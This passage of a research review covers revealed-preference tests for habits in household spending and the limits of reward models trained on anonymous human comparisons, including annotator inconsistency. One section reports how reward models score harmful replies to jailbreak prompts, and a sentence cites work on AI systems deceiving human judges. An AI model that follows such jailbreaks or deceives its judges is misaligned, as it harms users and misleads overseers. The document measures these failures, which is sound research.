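Turansick derives a general condition from the same idea. If only past consumption matters, people who chose the same thing should behave alike afterwards, no matter what else they could have chosen. If tastes last, their later behavior should also vary with the alternatives they had, because picking a song from a list of a thousand is stronger evidence of a listener's taste than playing the only song available. An analyst can use this condition only if the options vary for reasons unrelated to people's tastes. Recommenders usually violate this requirement because they select options to match the user.

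Even with this kind of data, we can't always tell whether people plan ahead. Turansick proves that we can't if people's first choices don't depend on what they will be offered later. In that case, the far-sighted smokers of Becker and Murphy's theory and smokers who never consider the future could produce the same record of choices.

### Testing for habits household by household

Researchers can also test these models on records of how people divide a budget among many goods. *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2022) derives a statistical test of this kind for a population whose tastes vary freely between people and over time. An earlier paper, *Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009), tests each household separately for habits, so differences between households can't be mistaken for habits.

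Crawford used a survey that followed Spanish households for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997 and divided their spending into 14 categories. He tested three models on the 2,388 households that bought tobacco:

- The static model takes the household's total spending in each quarter as given. It asks whether one fixed set of preferences could explain how the household divided that total among goods.
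- The life-cycle model also requires the household to spread its spending over time in the best possible way, with correct expectations about prices. A household fails if it could have bought the same quarterly baskets in a different order for less money, after adjusting for interest and impatience, because it would have had the same enjoyment more cheaply.
- The habit model is the life-cycle model with one addition: enjoyment also depends on how much tobacco the household bought in the previous quarter.

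In the habit model, the price someone pays for a good reflects both its value now and its effect on later enjoyment. A smoker who pays 5 for a pack may value it at 8 now but lose 3 of enjoyment next quarter because of the habit. Nobody observes the 8 or the 3, so a computer searches for values that add up to the observed price and make all the household's purchases consistent with the model. If it finds any, the household passes the test. Unlike most of the models economists use, the test requires no assumption about the formula for habits.

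About 24% of households passed the test when it allowed for habits, compared with under 5% when it didn't. The increase could mean that habits help explain people's choices, but a model can also achieve a high pass rate by ruling out very little. To check this, Crawford simulated households that spent their money at random and measured the share that failed each test, which is the test's power. A test with a power of 0.754 rejects 75.4% of random households and passes the other 24.6%.

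The economist Reinhard Selten proposed judging a model by its pass rate among real households minus its pass rate among random ones. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that fits real people no better than random ones would score 0. Applying his formula to Crawford's figures gives these scores:

| Model | Real households that pass | Power | Random households that pass | Selten's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
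| Static | 97.2% | 0.039 | 96.1% | 0.011 |
| Life-cycle | 4.6% | 0.969 | 3.1% | 0.015 |
| Habit, one past quarter of tobacco | 24.4% | 0.754 | 24.6% | −0.002 |
| Habit, two past quarters of tobacco | 91.3% | 0.202 | 79.8% | 0.115 |
| Habit, one past quarter of every good | 98.5% | 0.091 | 90.9% | 0.076 |

Adding the one-quarter habit raised the pass rate by about 20 points among real households and about 21 points among random ones, so the improvement is no evidence that these smokers had a habit of this kind. The static model's 97% figure is almost as uninformative, possibly because prices in the survey varied too little for most households to have had a chance to fail.

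The evidence for habits is stronger when the model lets them last longer. With two past quarters of tobacco, the pass rate was 11.5 percentage points higher for real households than for random ones, a gap far too large to be sampling error with 2,388 households. Allowing habits in every good also gives a higher score than any model in the first three rows. With both changes, only three households fail, but we learn little from this because almost no household could fail such a model.

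Even the best score only compares real households with random ones, and the two differ in many ways unrelated to habits. For example, most real households buy roughly the same things every quarter. It would be fairer to compare them with simulated households that have stable tastes and make occasional errors, because such behavior is the main alternative to the habit explanation.

The pass rates also depend on very small differences. Crawford calculated how much prices and interest rates would have to change for the failing households to pass the one-quarter test. For half of them, changing the interest rate by half a percentage point was enough. He knew only the national average rate, and households may have paid quite different rates on their loans, so many failures could be due to errors in the data. Among households that passed, the previous quarter's tobacco affected enjoyment about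 as much as the current quarter's, at the median. This estimate is also hard to trust, because random households passed just as often and the same calculation could be run on them.

The survey recorded one week of purchases and scaled them up to a quarter, relying partly on people's memories. Crawford warns that adding up purchases over long periods can smooth them in a way that looks like habit, so a household may pass the test without having a habit.

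### Habit or anticipation

Even if we knew that consumption in one period affects enjoyment in another, we might not know which way the effect runs. The guest who eats a light lunch before a big dinner, for example, is responding to a meal that hasn't happened yet. Crawford and Matthew Polisson later showed that no finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can distinguish habit from anticipation if the analyst makes no assumptions about the form of people's preferences.

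The reason is mostly that the habit and anticipation models assign the same values to different days. In the habit model, Tuesday's enjoyment depends on what the person had on Monday and Tuesday. In the anticipation model, Monday's enjoyment depends on what they have on Monday and will have on Tuesday. Both models add up a value for each pair of neighbouring days. Assigning every value to the day before multiplies them all, and so the total, by the same discount factor, which doesn't change the best plan. The two models could disagree about the first and last days, but a finite record doesn't include what came before or after.

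The equivalence depends on people knowing what is coming. Nobody can anticipate an unexpected gift of coffee, so if it changes what someone wants the next day, the effect must run forwards in time. This is one reason to prefer experiments that randomise what people have consumed.

People in experiments can also repeat choices for reasons other than habit. Mel Win Khaw and Oskar Zorrilla found inertia in people's choices in an experiment, and habit models failed to explain it. People might repeat a choice to avoid thinking about it again. In that case the last choice would affect the next one, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that the person has come to want the chosen option more.

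### Habits for sugar rather than for brands

The habits discussed so far are for a brand or a type of product. But someone who switches from one sugary cereal to another may be tired of the brand and still have a habit for sugar. The switch would look like variety seeking in a model of brands and like persistence in a model of ingredients. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (Auer, 2026) extends Crawford's test to habits for product characteristics.

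Auer illustrates why this could matter with a temporary tax on sugar, assuming that sugar is habit-forming. Without the tax, a person consumes 2 units in the first period and 3 in the second. A tax in the first period alone cuts consumption to 1.8 in that period and to 2.9 in the second, after the tax has ended. A model without habits could predict the first fall correctly but would miss the second, so it would underestimate the total reduction by a third.

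Auer then applied the test to the cereal purchases of 2,282 American households in 2010 and 2011. She described each of 801 products by 23 characteristics, such as sugar, fibre and brand, and allowed for habits in sugar and sodium. To pass, a household had to have a set of values for the characteristics that explained the prices of the cereals it bought, and its purchases over time had to be consistent with those values.

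When the model included habits, 54.69% of households passed, compared with 52.37% without them. The difference comes from 53 households that failed without habits and passed with them. Any household that passes without habits must also pass with them, because the computer can always set the effect of the habit to zero. Auer reports that the chance of such a one-sided result is less than one in a thousand trillion if neither model fits better, but this doesn't show whether 53 is more than the extra flexibility would produce by itself.

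Changing which characteristics could be habit-forming made almost no difference. The pass rate was 54.60% when only sugar could be habit-forming, 54.65% when only sodium could, and 54.69% when all 23 characteristics could. Auer says that the results are not evidence of large sugar or sodium habits. Most failures came from the requirement that similar cereals have related prices. When she removed it by treating every cereal as a separate good, 99.56% of households passed with habits and 92.59% passed without them.

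Auer's results for households whose prices did fit give some further support for habits. She measured how much she had to relax the model before each household's purchases became consistent with it, and she generally had to relax it less with habits than without. The same objection applies, since the model with habits is more flexible and so never needs more relaxing.

The test may also have used the wrong timescale. Auer divided each household's record into periods long enough to contain at least one purchase, and the median period lasted 98 days. Someone could get tired of a cereal and recover several times within a single period, and the test would measure only the total.

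## What reward models learn when context is hidden

Economists can look for habits in shopping records because they know which household made each purchase, and when. A reward model usually trains on comparisons that record neither. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns. They write the value of an option as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context, anything that affects the person's judgement but is missing from the model's input. In each comparison, z takes a random value, the person picks the option with the higher u, and the model receives only the pick.

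In one of the paper's examples, annotators' preferences depend on the day of the week, but the model ignores the date. The hidden context z can also be who is answering, which instructions they are following, or a random error in how they judge each option. Satiation fits too, with z as what the person has recently consumed. Because the definition covers both states and noise, the theory applies whichever one caused a changed answer.

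### Why frequent winners get the highest scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks options by Borda count if every pair appears equally often. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

At the best fit, the model's predicted wins for each option must equal its actual wins, because otherwise changing the option's score would improve the fit. Suppose soup won more often than toast but got a lower score. The model would then give soup a lower chance than toast of beating each of the other dishes, and a less than even chance of beating toast. It would predict fewer wins for soup than for toast, which contradicts the actual results. So the dish with more wins must have the higher score.

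An option's Borda count also equals its average percentile among all the options, so beating a rival by 1 counts as much as beating it by 100. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Mentioning the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, greatly helps a minority of its users but slightly inconveniences the high-income majority. Mentioning it has the higher mean value but loses most comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. In other cases, giving less weight to strong preferences could help by stopping a small group with extreme views from dominating.

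Hidden context can also produce the result in Xing's example, where the option that beat every rival came second. In a case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, recast here as a choice among three dishes, curry is worth 10 on 60% of occasions and 0 otherwise. Soup is worth 3 on 90% of occasions and 1 otherwise, and toast is always worth 2. Curry has the highest mean value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But soup gets the highest score because it beats curry 40% of the time and toast 90% of the time, an average of 65%.

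People who know how the scoring works could exploit it. A curry lover could claim to prefer toast to soup, which would lower soup's score and help curry finish first. Some answers that look like errors might therefore be strategic.

### Satiation as hidden context

Suppose a diner repeatedly chooses between two dishes. Dish A is worth 10 to the diner on 40% of occasions and 0 on the rest, when the diner is satiated with it. Dish B is always worth 1. A's mean value is 4, but the diner chooses it in only 40% of comparisons. The log-odds of choosing A are log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so the reward model scores A 0.41 below B.

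| What the system serves | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|
| Always B, which has the higher score | 1.0 |
| Always A | 4.0 |
| A when the diner is fresh, B when satiated | 4.6 |

A system that follows the scores serves the higher-scoring dish every time, which is the worst of these three policies. Serving the other dish every time would be better.

This example is simplified in that the diner's satiation doesn't depend on what the system serves. Suppose instead that each serving of A satiates the diner until the next occasion has passed. Serving A every time would give 10 once and 0 after that, so always serving B would be better, and alternating the two would average 5.5. The reward model would have led to the better constant policy, always serving B, but only by luck, since the comparisons contained no information about the effects of serving A.

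If A were worth 2 when fresh instead of 10, its mean would be 0.8, and always serving B would beat always serving A. But A would still win 40% of comparisons, so no amount of this data could distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no method can always rank options by their mean value from such comparisons alone.

Accurate ratings would contain the missing information. If a diner rated A as 10 on four occasions and 0 on six, the average would be 4, and standard regression would recover it. In practice, people's ratings also depend on how they use the scale.

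Even when context is hidden, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their mean values if every option's value varies around its mean in the same way and independently of the others, and the variation meets a mild condition. This might be roughly true of random errors in judging similar essays. It is false for the diner, because A's value varies a lot and B's doesn't vary at all. The values of two rich desserts would vary by more similar amounts, but eating one may also satiate the diner with the other, in which case they wouldn't vary independently. Even with a correct ranking by mean, the system would serve A every time, for an average of 4 instead of 4.6.

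### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible values for each option. One version outputs a mean and a variance, which define a bell curve, and the other assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. Training adjusts these outputs to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The spread of these values is meant to represent the effect of hidden context, so it shouldn't disappear as the dataset grows.

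They also define a measure of how much the options themselves explain:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an option)

An r² of 1 would mean that hidden context had no effect. Lower values mean that more of the variation comes from factors missing from the model's input.

To test the method, the researchers used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators had compared some chatbot responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The combined data did not state which standard applied to each comparison, but models could initially infer it from the prompts, because most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed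 with them 63% of the time.

They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The "cautious" models in the table score each response by a value near the bottom of its range (the 1st percentile) instead of its mean.

| Reward model | Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
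|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious model scored the harmful response higher about half as often as the standard model trained on the same labels, and was only 2 points less accurate. The improvement came entirely from the caution, since without it both distributional models did worse than the standard one. Caution makes sense when an option might be harmful, but it would not help the diner. A's value near the bottom of its range is 0, so a cautious system would always serve B.

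The r² measure detected the mixture, since it was lower on the combined labels than on either kind alone. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the version with ten values, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. But a single r² is hard to interpret, because 0.53 came from mixed labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other. A developer would need a comparison dataset without the suspected hidden context, and may not have one.

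The method also cannot identify the missing variable. Suppose A wins 40% of comparisons in an anonymous dataset. Every diner may be satiated with A 60% of the time, or 60% of diners may never like A, or everyone may be choosing with a lot of random error. The data could be identical in all three cases, but the best response differs. The system should track each diner's recent meals in the first case and learn each diner's tastes in the second. In the third, it can do little except average the choices.

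Allowing for a spread doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. A bell curve is symmetric, so if A loses 60% of its comparisons with B, the mean-and-variance version must give A the lower mean. The version with ten values can represent a dish that is usually poor and occasionally excellent, but comparisons with B alone don't reveal how excellent the dish is at its best.

### What response times add

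People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so recording decision times could supply some of the missing information. Psychologists often describe such choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one option. The evidence fluctuates randomly, but its average speed equals the difference in value between the options. If we ignore the decision times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with β equal to twice the threshold.

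For a careful person with a high threshold, the average decision time is roughly the threshold divided by the difference in value. The diner prefers A by 9 when fresh and B by 1 when satiated, so choosing B takes about nine times as long as choosing A. The diner chooses A less often, but the speed of those choices is evidence that the diner cares more about them.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an estimate. They record each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. They prove that if the threshold is known, this average has the right expected value for any mixture of preferences, even if each person answers only once. For the diner, the average would approach 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 1 = 3, which is A's mean of 4 minus B's value of 1. They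 also show how to estimate an unknown threshold from the response times, mainly the fastest ones.

With response times as well as choices, enough data would therefore identify the correct average preference, which choices alone can't do. Echenique and colleagues considered differences between people, but the same calculation works for one person in different states if the threshold stays the same. It still recovers only an average, which doesn't show when the diner is satiated, so a system relying on it would serve A every time.

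In simulations, the error of the estimate from choices alone stopped falling as the data grew, while the error of the estimate that also used response times kept falling. Another test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. It compared each estimate with the average of preferences fitted to each person separately, using a measure of similarity where 1 is a perfect match. Estimates from anonymous choices reached about 0.994, and adding response times raised this to 0.998. The gain is small, and the average was itself based on choices alone, so the test can't show that either estimate matched people's true preferences.

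The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. An annotator who becomes less careful when tired will answer faster, which the method could wrongly treat as a sign of stronger preferences. Long chatbot responses also take longer to read, which has nothing to do with how people compare them. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets for chatbots don't yet record response times. An earlier economics paper, *Time will tell* (2018), used response times to recover preferences with few or no assumptions about how random errors are distributed. It also derived conditions that choices and response times must satisfy if its model is correct, so the model can be tested against real data.

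### Adapting to a few examples

Another approach is to show a reward model a few of a person's recent choices and let it adapt. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, do this with a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots. The network predicts the person's next choice from these examples without retraining.

A simplified one-layer transformer will provably mispredict some people, however many of their choices it sees. It averages the examples and applies a fixed linear rule to that average, but choice frequencies barely change once a preference is strong. With β at 1, people choose the higher-valued option 99.3% of the time when the value gap is 5, and 99.995% of the time when it is 10. No linear rule can undo this flattening for everyone. Average response time still falls by about half as the gap grows from 5 to 10.

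Sun and colleagues prove this only for the simplified network, though they present it as a fundamental limit of binary choices. If one person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β, ordinary logistic regression can recover their preferences from enough varied comparisons. So at least part of the failure comes from the network rather than the data.

Their solution is to divide the average choice by the average response time, which gives a number proportional to the difference in value. This works if the people in the average share the same preferences, but it fails for the diner if fresh and satiated occasions are mixed. The average choice is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and since response times are always positive, the ratio still favours B. Echenique and colleagues use a weighted average, which avoids this problem because it treats each response separately.

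In simulations with GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, when the model was given only choices, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 69.4% on people unlike those in the training data. When it was also given response times, accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 87.5%. Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food at random from the pair they chose. After 16 example choices, the model predicted unfamiliar people's choices with 70.5% accuracy with response times and 63.1% without them.

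These experiments tested the method on new people, but not on familiar people whose state had changed. The method might adapt to satiation if all the examples came from the person's current state. That may be realistic for an annotator who makes dozens of comparisons in an afternoon, but a diner's satiation would probably wear off long before the sixteenth meal.

### Inferring the state from history

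A system with a longer record can try to infer the person's state from everything that has happened so far. In *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' ability to follow changing preferences, the value of a response depends on the user's current state, but the model sees only past conversations. Real chat logs can't establish which response is correct, because several different sequences of states could explain the same conversations. *HorizonBench* therefore generates its conversations from a sequence of states chosen in advance, so the correct answer is known. However, results on such data may not carry over to people whose states change in other ways.

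Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, model a person whose internal state changes during an interaction, such as a reader who becomes amused or frustrated as a chatbot's answer unfolds. The next state can depend on everything the chatbot has written and on all the reader's earlier states. (The reverse problem, in which the human judge sees less than the system, is the subject of *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).)

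The simplest solution is to treat each possible history as a separate situation, but the number of histories grows too quickly. With ten possible events at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories after twenty steps, and almost none will ever occur twice. Kausik and colleagues design learning methods whose theoretical guarantees avoid this growth. They also find that using the whole history can work well when each state builds on the last in a regular way, as satiation does in Baucells and Sarin's model. The results from Kausik and colleagues are mathematical and include no data from people. Because the system learns only which states tend to follow each observed history, it would also miss satiation caused by an unrecorded meal.

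In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) give the system a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. At every step the system predicts how the state may have changed, then uses Bayes' rule to update the belief with any new signal. The reward is the average of the states' rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

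Suppose the system starts with a 40% probability that the diner is fresh. Diners scroll past a photo of A 80% of the time when satiated and 20% of the time when fresh. If this diner scrolls past, the probability of being fresh falls to

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.14

The expected value of A is now 1.4, so the system should still serve it. If the diner scrolls past a second photo before their state changes, the probability falls to 4% and the expected value of A falls to 0.4, so the system should switch to B. The probabilities matter because a system that acted only on the most likely state would have served B from the start.

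The accuracy of the belief depends on a model of how states change, which the system must also learn. Zolnouri and Cayci separate the resulting error into parts. More comparisons reduce the sampling error, but not the error from a wrong model of the states. Their guarantee also requires the system to recover quickly from mistakes in its belief, which is easier when a person's current state does little to predict their next one. Suppose a fresh diner has a 90% chance of staying fresh at each step, and a satiated one has a 90% chance of staying satiated. The guarantee requires a certain quantity to be below 1, but for this diner it is 2.24, even with the photo signal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work here. But the theory does not guarantee that it works for slow changes such as habits, and the method was tested only on simulated data.

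In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to change their priorities as circumstances changed. In one simulation, an agent waits in a queue for food and can cut in line, which saves energy but lowers its morality score. The agent uses its recent history to infer how much weight to give each goal, then acts on those weights. It succeeded in 40% of episodes, compared with 25% for the best alternative. In a maze with sudden deadlines and hazards, it succeeded in 59% of episodes, while agents with fixed or rule-based priorities almost never did.

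These results are good evidence that changing priorities can help an agent, but weak evidence that a system can infer a person's priorities. The agent received a separate reward for each goal, whereas a reward model is given only the option a person chose. Cao and colleagues also trained the agent to give less weight to goals it couldn't currently achieve. A hungry person with no food nearby still wants to eat, but a system that made the same adjustment when modeling that person would wrongly infer that food mattered less to them.

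### Giving recent choices more weight

If people's tastes change permanently, a system can learn the new ones by relying more on recent data. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) lets the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula vary with time and points out that standard training treats such changes as noise. Its method trains a language model directly on dated comparisons and multiplies each comparison's loss by a power of γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison ten steps older than the newest counts for about 60% as much. The theory assumes a limit on the total amount of change, but no particular pattern.

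To test the method, Son and colleagues simulated preference drift. In some experiments, one reward model labelled the older comparisons and another labelled the newer ones, with a sudden or gradual switch between them. Their method clearly outperformed standard training when preferences drifted and did equally well when they didn't. However, no human preferences changed during these experiments, and the method is designed only to match preferences at the end of the record.

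Discounting old choices is a poor fit for states that pass and return. For the listener who alternates between two songs, it always gives slightly more weight to the song played last, because that song's most recent play is one step newer. With γ at 0.9, the fitted model gives that song a 53% chance of being chosen next. But the listener has just tired of it and will choose the other one, so the model's top prediction is wrong every time.

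## What happens when annotators judge the same thing twice

Asking the same question again is the obvious way to find out whether an answer was a fluke. Test–retest agreement is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked the same question later. Developers usually measure agreement between different annotators instead. Two annotators who want different things will disagree even if each would answer the same way every time.

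Annotators can also agree and all be wrong. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They warn that teams often treat agreement as proof of quality, although annotators may have misread the instructions in the same way. Agreement is weak evidence that the same annotator would give the same answer again, or that the answer would be correct.

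Annotators can agree with themselves much more closely than they agree with each other. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected scores from nearly 1,400 people who talked with 21 chatbots and rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. In 40 cases, different people scored the same answer to the same prompt, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. In 44 cases, the same person scored an identical answer more than once, and those scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median difference of 1 point. Eight people's scores for the greeting "Hello! How can I assist you today?" ranged from 21 to 100, while one person who scored it three times gave it 97, 93 and 97.

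However, these repeats usually occurred because two chatbots gave the same reply to one prompt, so the person saw both copies together and could match the scores. The 5.8 points mostly measure how precisely people use a slider. Annotators are rarely asked to judge the same thing on separate occasions. In 2025, Abercrombie and colleagues found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

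*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tests a questionnaire about how well an AI system's values match the user's. The researchers chose not to ask anyone to retake it, because they expected people's answers to change as they interacted with the system. But a repeat with no interaction in between would have shown how much the answers vary without it.

### Films and chatbot answers

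In 2009, recommender researchers Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver asked people to rate the same films on three occasions. A person's ratings typically differed by between 0.56 and 0.82 stars from one occasion to another. In a follow-up, Amatriain and colleagues used repeat ratings to clean the data, which made recommendations more accurate. They called the variation noise, but the gain in accuracy doesn't rule out that some of it was predictable, since a person's mood or memory of a film may have changed between ratings.

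In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person and the other did not. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Comparisons | Same side three days later |
|---|---|---|
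| One answer slightly better | 29 | 17 (59%) |
| One answer much better | 46 | 34 (74%) |
| All | 75 | 51 (68%) |

An annotator who picked a side by coin flip would match their first choice half the time. They would match it less often if they sometimes said "about the same" on the second visit, which seems to have counted as a change. The answers as a whole matched more often than coin flipping would produce, so they contain real information. For slight preferences alone, the margin of error is about 18 points, so we can't rule out coin flipping. The difference between slight and strong preferences could also be due to chance, although it is in the direction the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

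The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, and it correctly predicted 72.8% of them for people who were not in its training data. That is close to the 74% rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences, but the model may still have room to improve. If someone picks the same favourite of two options 85% of the time, with independent errors, two of their choices will match 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, but a model that always predicts the favourite will be right 85% of the time.

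### Attention and fatigue

Annotators may also change their answers because they get tired or read carelessly. The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average. In Li, Mire and colleagues' (2026) *PluriHarms*, a dataset of harm ratings, 100 people each rated 150 prompts. Neither study repeated early items at the end of the session, so neither can show whether tired people would have rated them differently.

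Trends within a session are hard to interpret without such repeats. In PRISM, average scores rose after the first turn of a conversation. From the second turn onwards, people talked only with the chatbot they had scored highest, so we would expect scores to rise even if their standards had not changed.

The way annotators read gives some indirect evidence about why their judgements change. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of chatbot answers so that 300 annotators had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Annotators went back to a section they had already read in 54% of trials, and they often skipped the later parts of answers. Someone who misses an error near the end of an answer on Monday and notices it on Tuesday will change their judgement even though what they want hasn't changed.

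Annotators who re-read answers agreed with one another more, while longer reading times were associated with less agreement. Slow reading may therefore indicate a hard comparison rather than a careless annotator. We can't learn much about fatigue from the experiment, because each person judged only ten pairs, in random order. Random ordering keeps fatigue from systematically affecting some pairs more than others, but it doesn't make tired annotators more careful.

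### Opinions that form during the question

Evidence for non-attitudes, which are answers with no preference behind them, goes back to 1964. That year, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, and he concluded that many of them had no real attitude on the issue. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions, which would produce inconsistent answers even from people with real opinions.

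Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to the annotators who train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They note that people may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can change dramatically when people are free to say "I don't know". Non-attitudes also fail to predict what people do or what they think about related issues.

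Other people form a preference while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher value when asked to put a number on each. Describing a treatment as having a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate can also change people's choices.

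The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people's answers change because they hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind. On this view, a person can change their answer and still have views. Averaging their answers over many occasions would show which way their considerations lean, and someone who knew what the person had just been reading might predict their next answer.

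How similar two texts seem can depend heavily on which consideration people use. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators how similar pairs of chatbot answers were overall, then how similar they were in meaning and in form. One pair scored 2 out of 5 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. An annotator who thought mainly about meaning one day and form the next could change their overall rating from 3 to 1 without changing their mind about either.

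### The case that many answers are not preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. Personalised reward models don't solve this problem, because they assume each annotator has a stable preference to learn. The paper divides annotators' answers into four categories and applies these to 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same chatbot.

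| Category | What the answer reflects | What to do with it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Whatever seemed relevant at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty task | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person's values, even if unsettled | Train on it | 1 |

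One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues could think of no preference that would explain this, so they called it a non-attitude. Another annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the answer could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive. In a case they classed as an artefact, the chatbot had repeated the user's words, and the annotator scored the reply 47 one time and 1 the other.

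PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared the same person's ratings of similar ones. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three made the same request in different words. Within those three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in the other. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, but people rated it at least 15 points less harmful than the other in 7.9% of 392 comparisons.

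People could disagree about whether the reactor prompts are equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. The second sounds a little more like an engineering question, and its average rating was 15 points lower. That can't explain a fall from 100 to 0, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent checks would strengthen the result.

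### What the PRISM cases measure

The 44 cases include only large differences, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The categories also rest largely on what the conversation was about. Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and all four in which the user had asked for a piece of work as constructed preferences. They take this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they had used the type of content to help assign the categories. They did not observe the annotators' thinking or state.

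PRISM's design also makes it doubtful that most of these cases are repeats over time. In the first turn of a conversation, people saw answers from up to four different chatbots. In each later turn, they saw two answers from the chatbot they had scored highest. Several of the quoted cases clearly come from later turns, including one in which the user thanks the chatbot for its advice, so many of the 44 cases were probably two identical answers shown side by side.

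If so, the rival answers can't explain the different scores, because both copies had the same rivals. A change of mood or opinion is also unlikely, because almost no time had passed. The slider may be a better explanation. Kirk and colleagues found a spike in scores at exactly 50, where the slider sits if nobody moves it. Of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues quote, four include a score of exactly 50. An annotator who scored one copy 100 and left the other slider untouched would seem to have no stable opinion.

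No turn shows the same chatbot more than twice, so the greeting must have appeared in at least two turns, possibly beside different rival answers. A plain greeting could seem perfect next to a broken reply and dull next to a warmer one. This could easily produce a moderate change in score, but a range from 10 to 100 is harder to explain. Ghafouri and colleagues' coding scheme doesn't record the rival answers or the time between ratings, so it can't show why the scores differed.

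The wider PRISM figures have a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings among 683 candidate pairs, or 19.9%, but only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers. They also report that the typical annotator gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure fits better with another check in the paper, which found 43,933 similar pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM's opening turns alone contain up to 48,066 pairs of different answers to the same prompt, so most of the similar pairs are probably of this kind, and the task asked people to give different answers different scores.

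### The harm verdicts that flip

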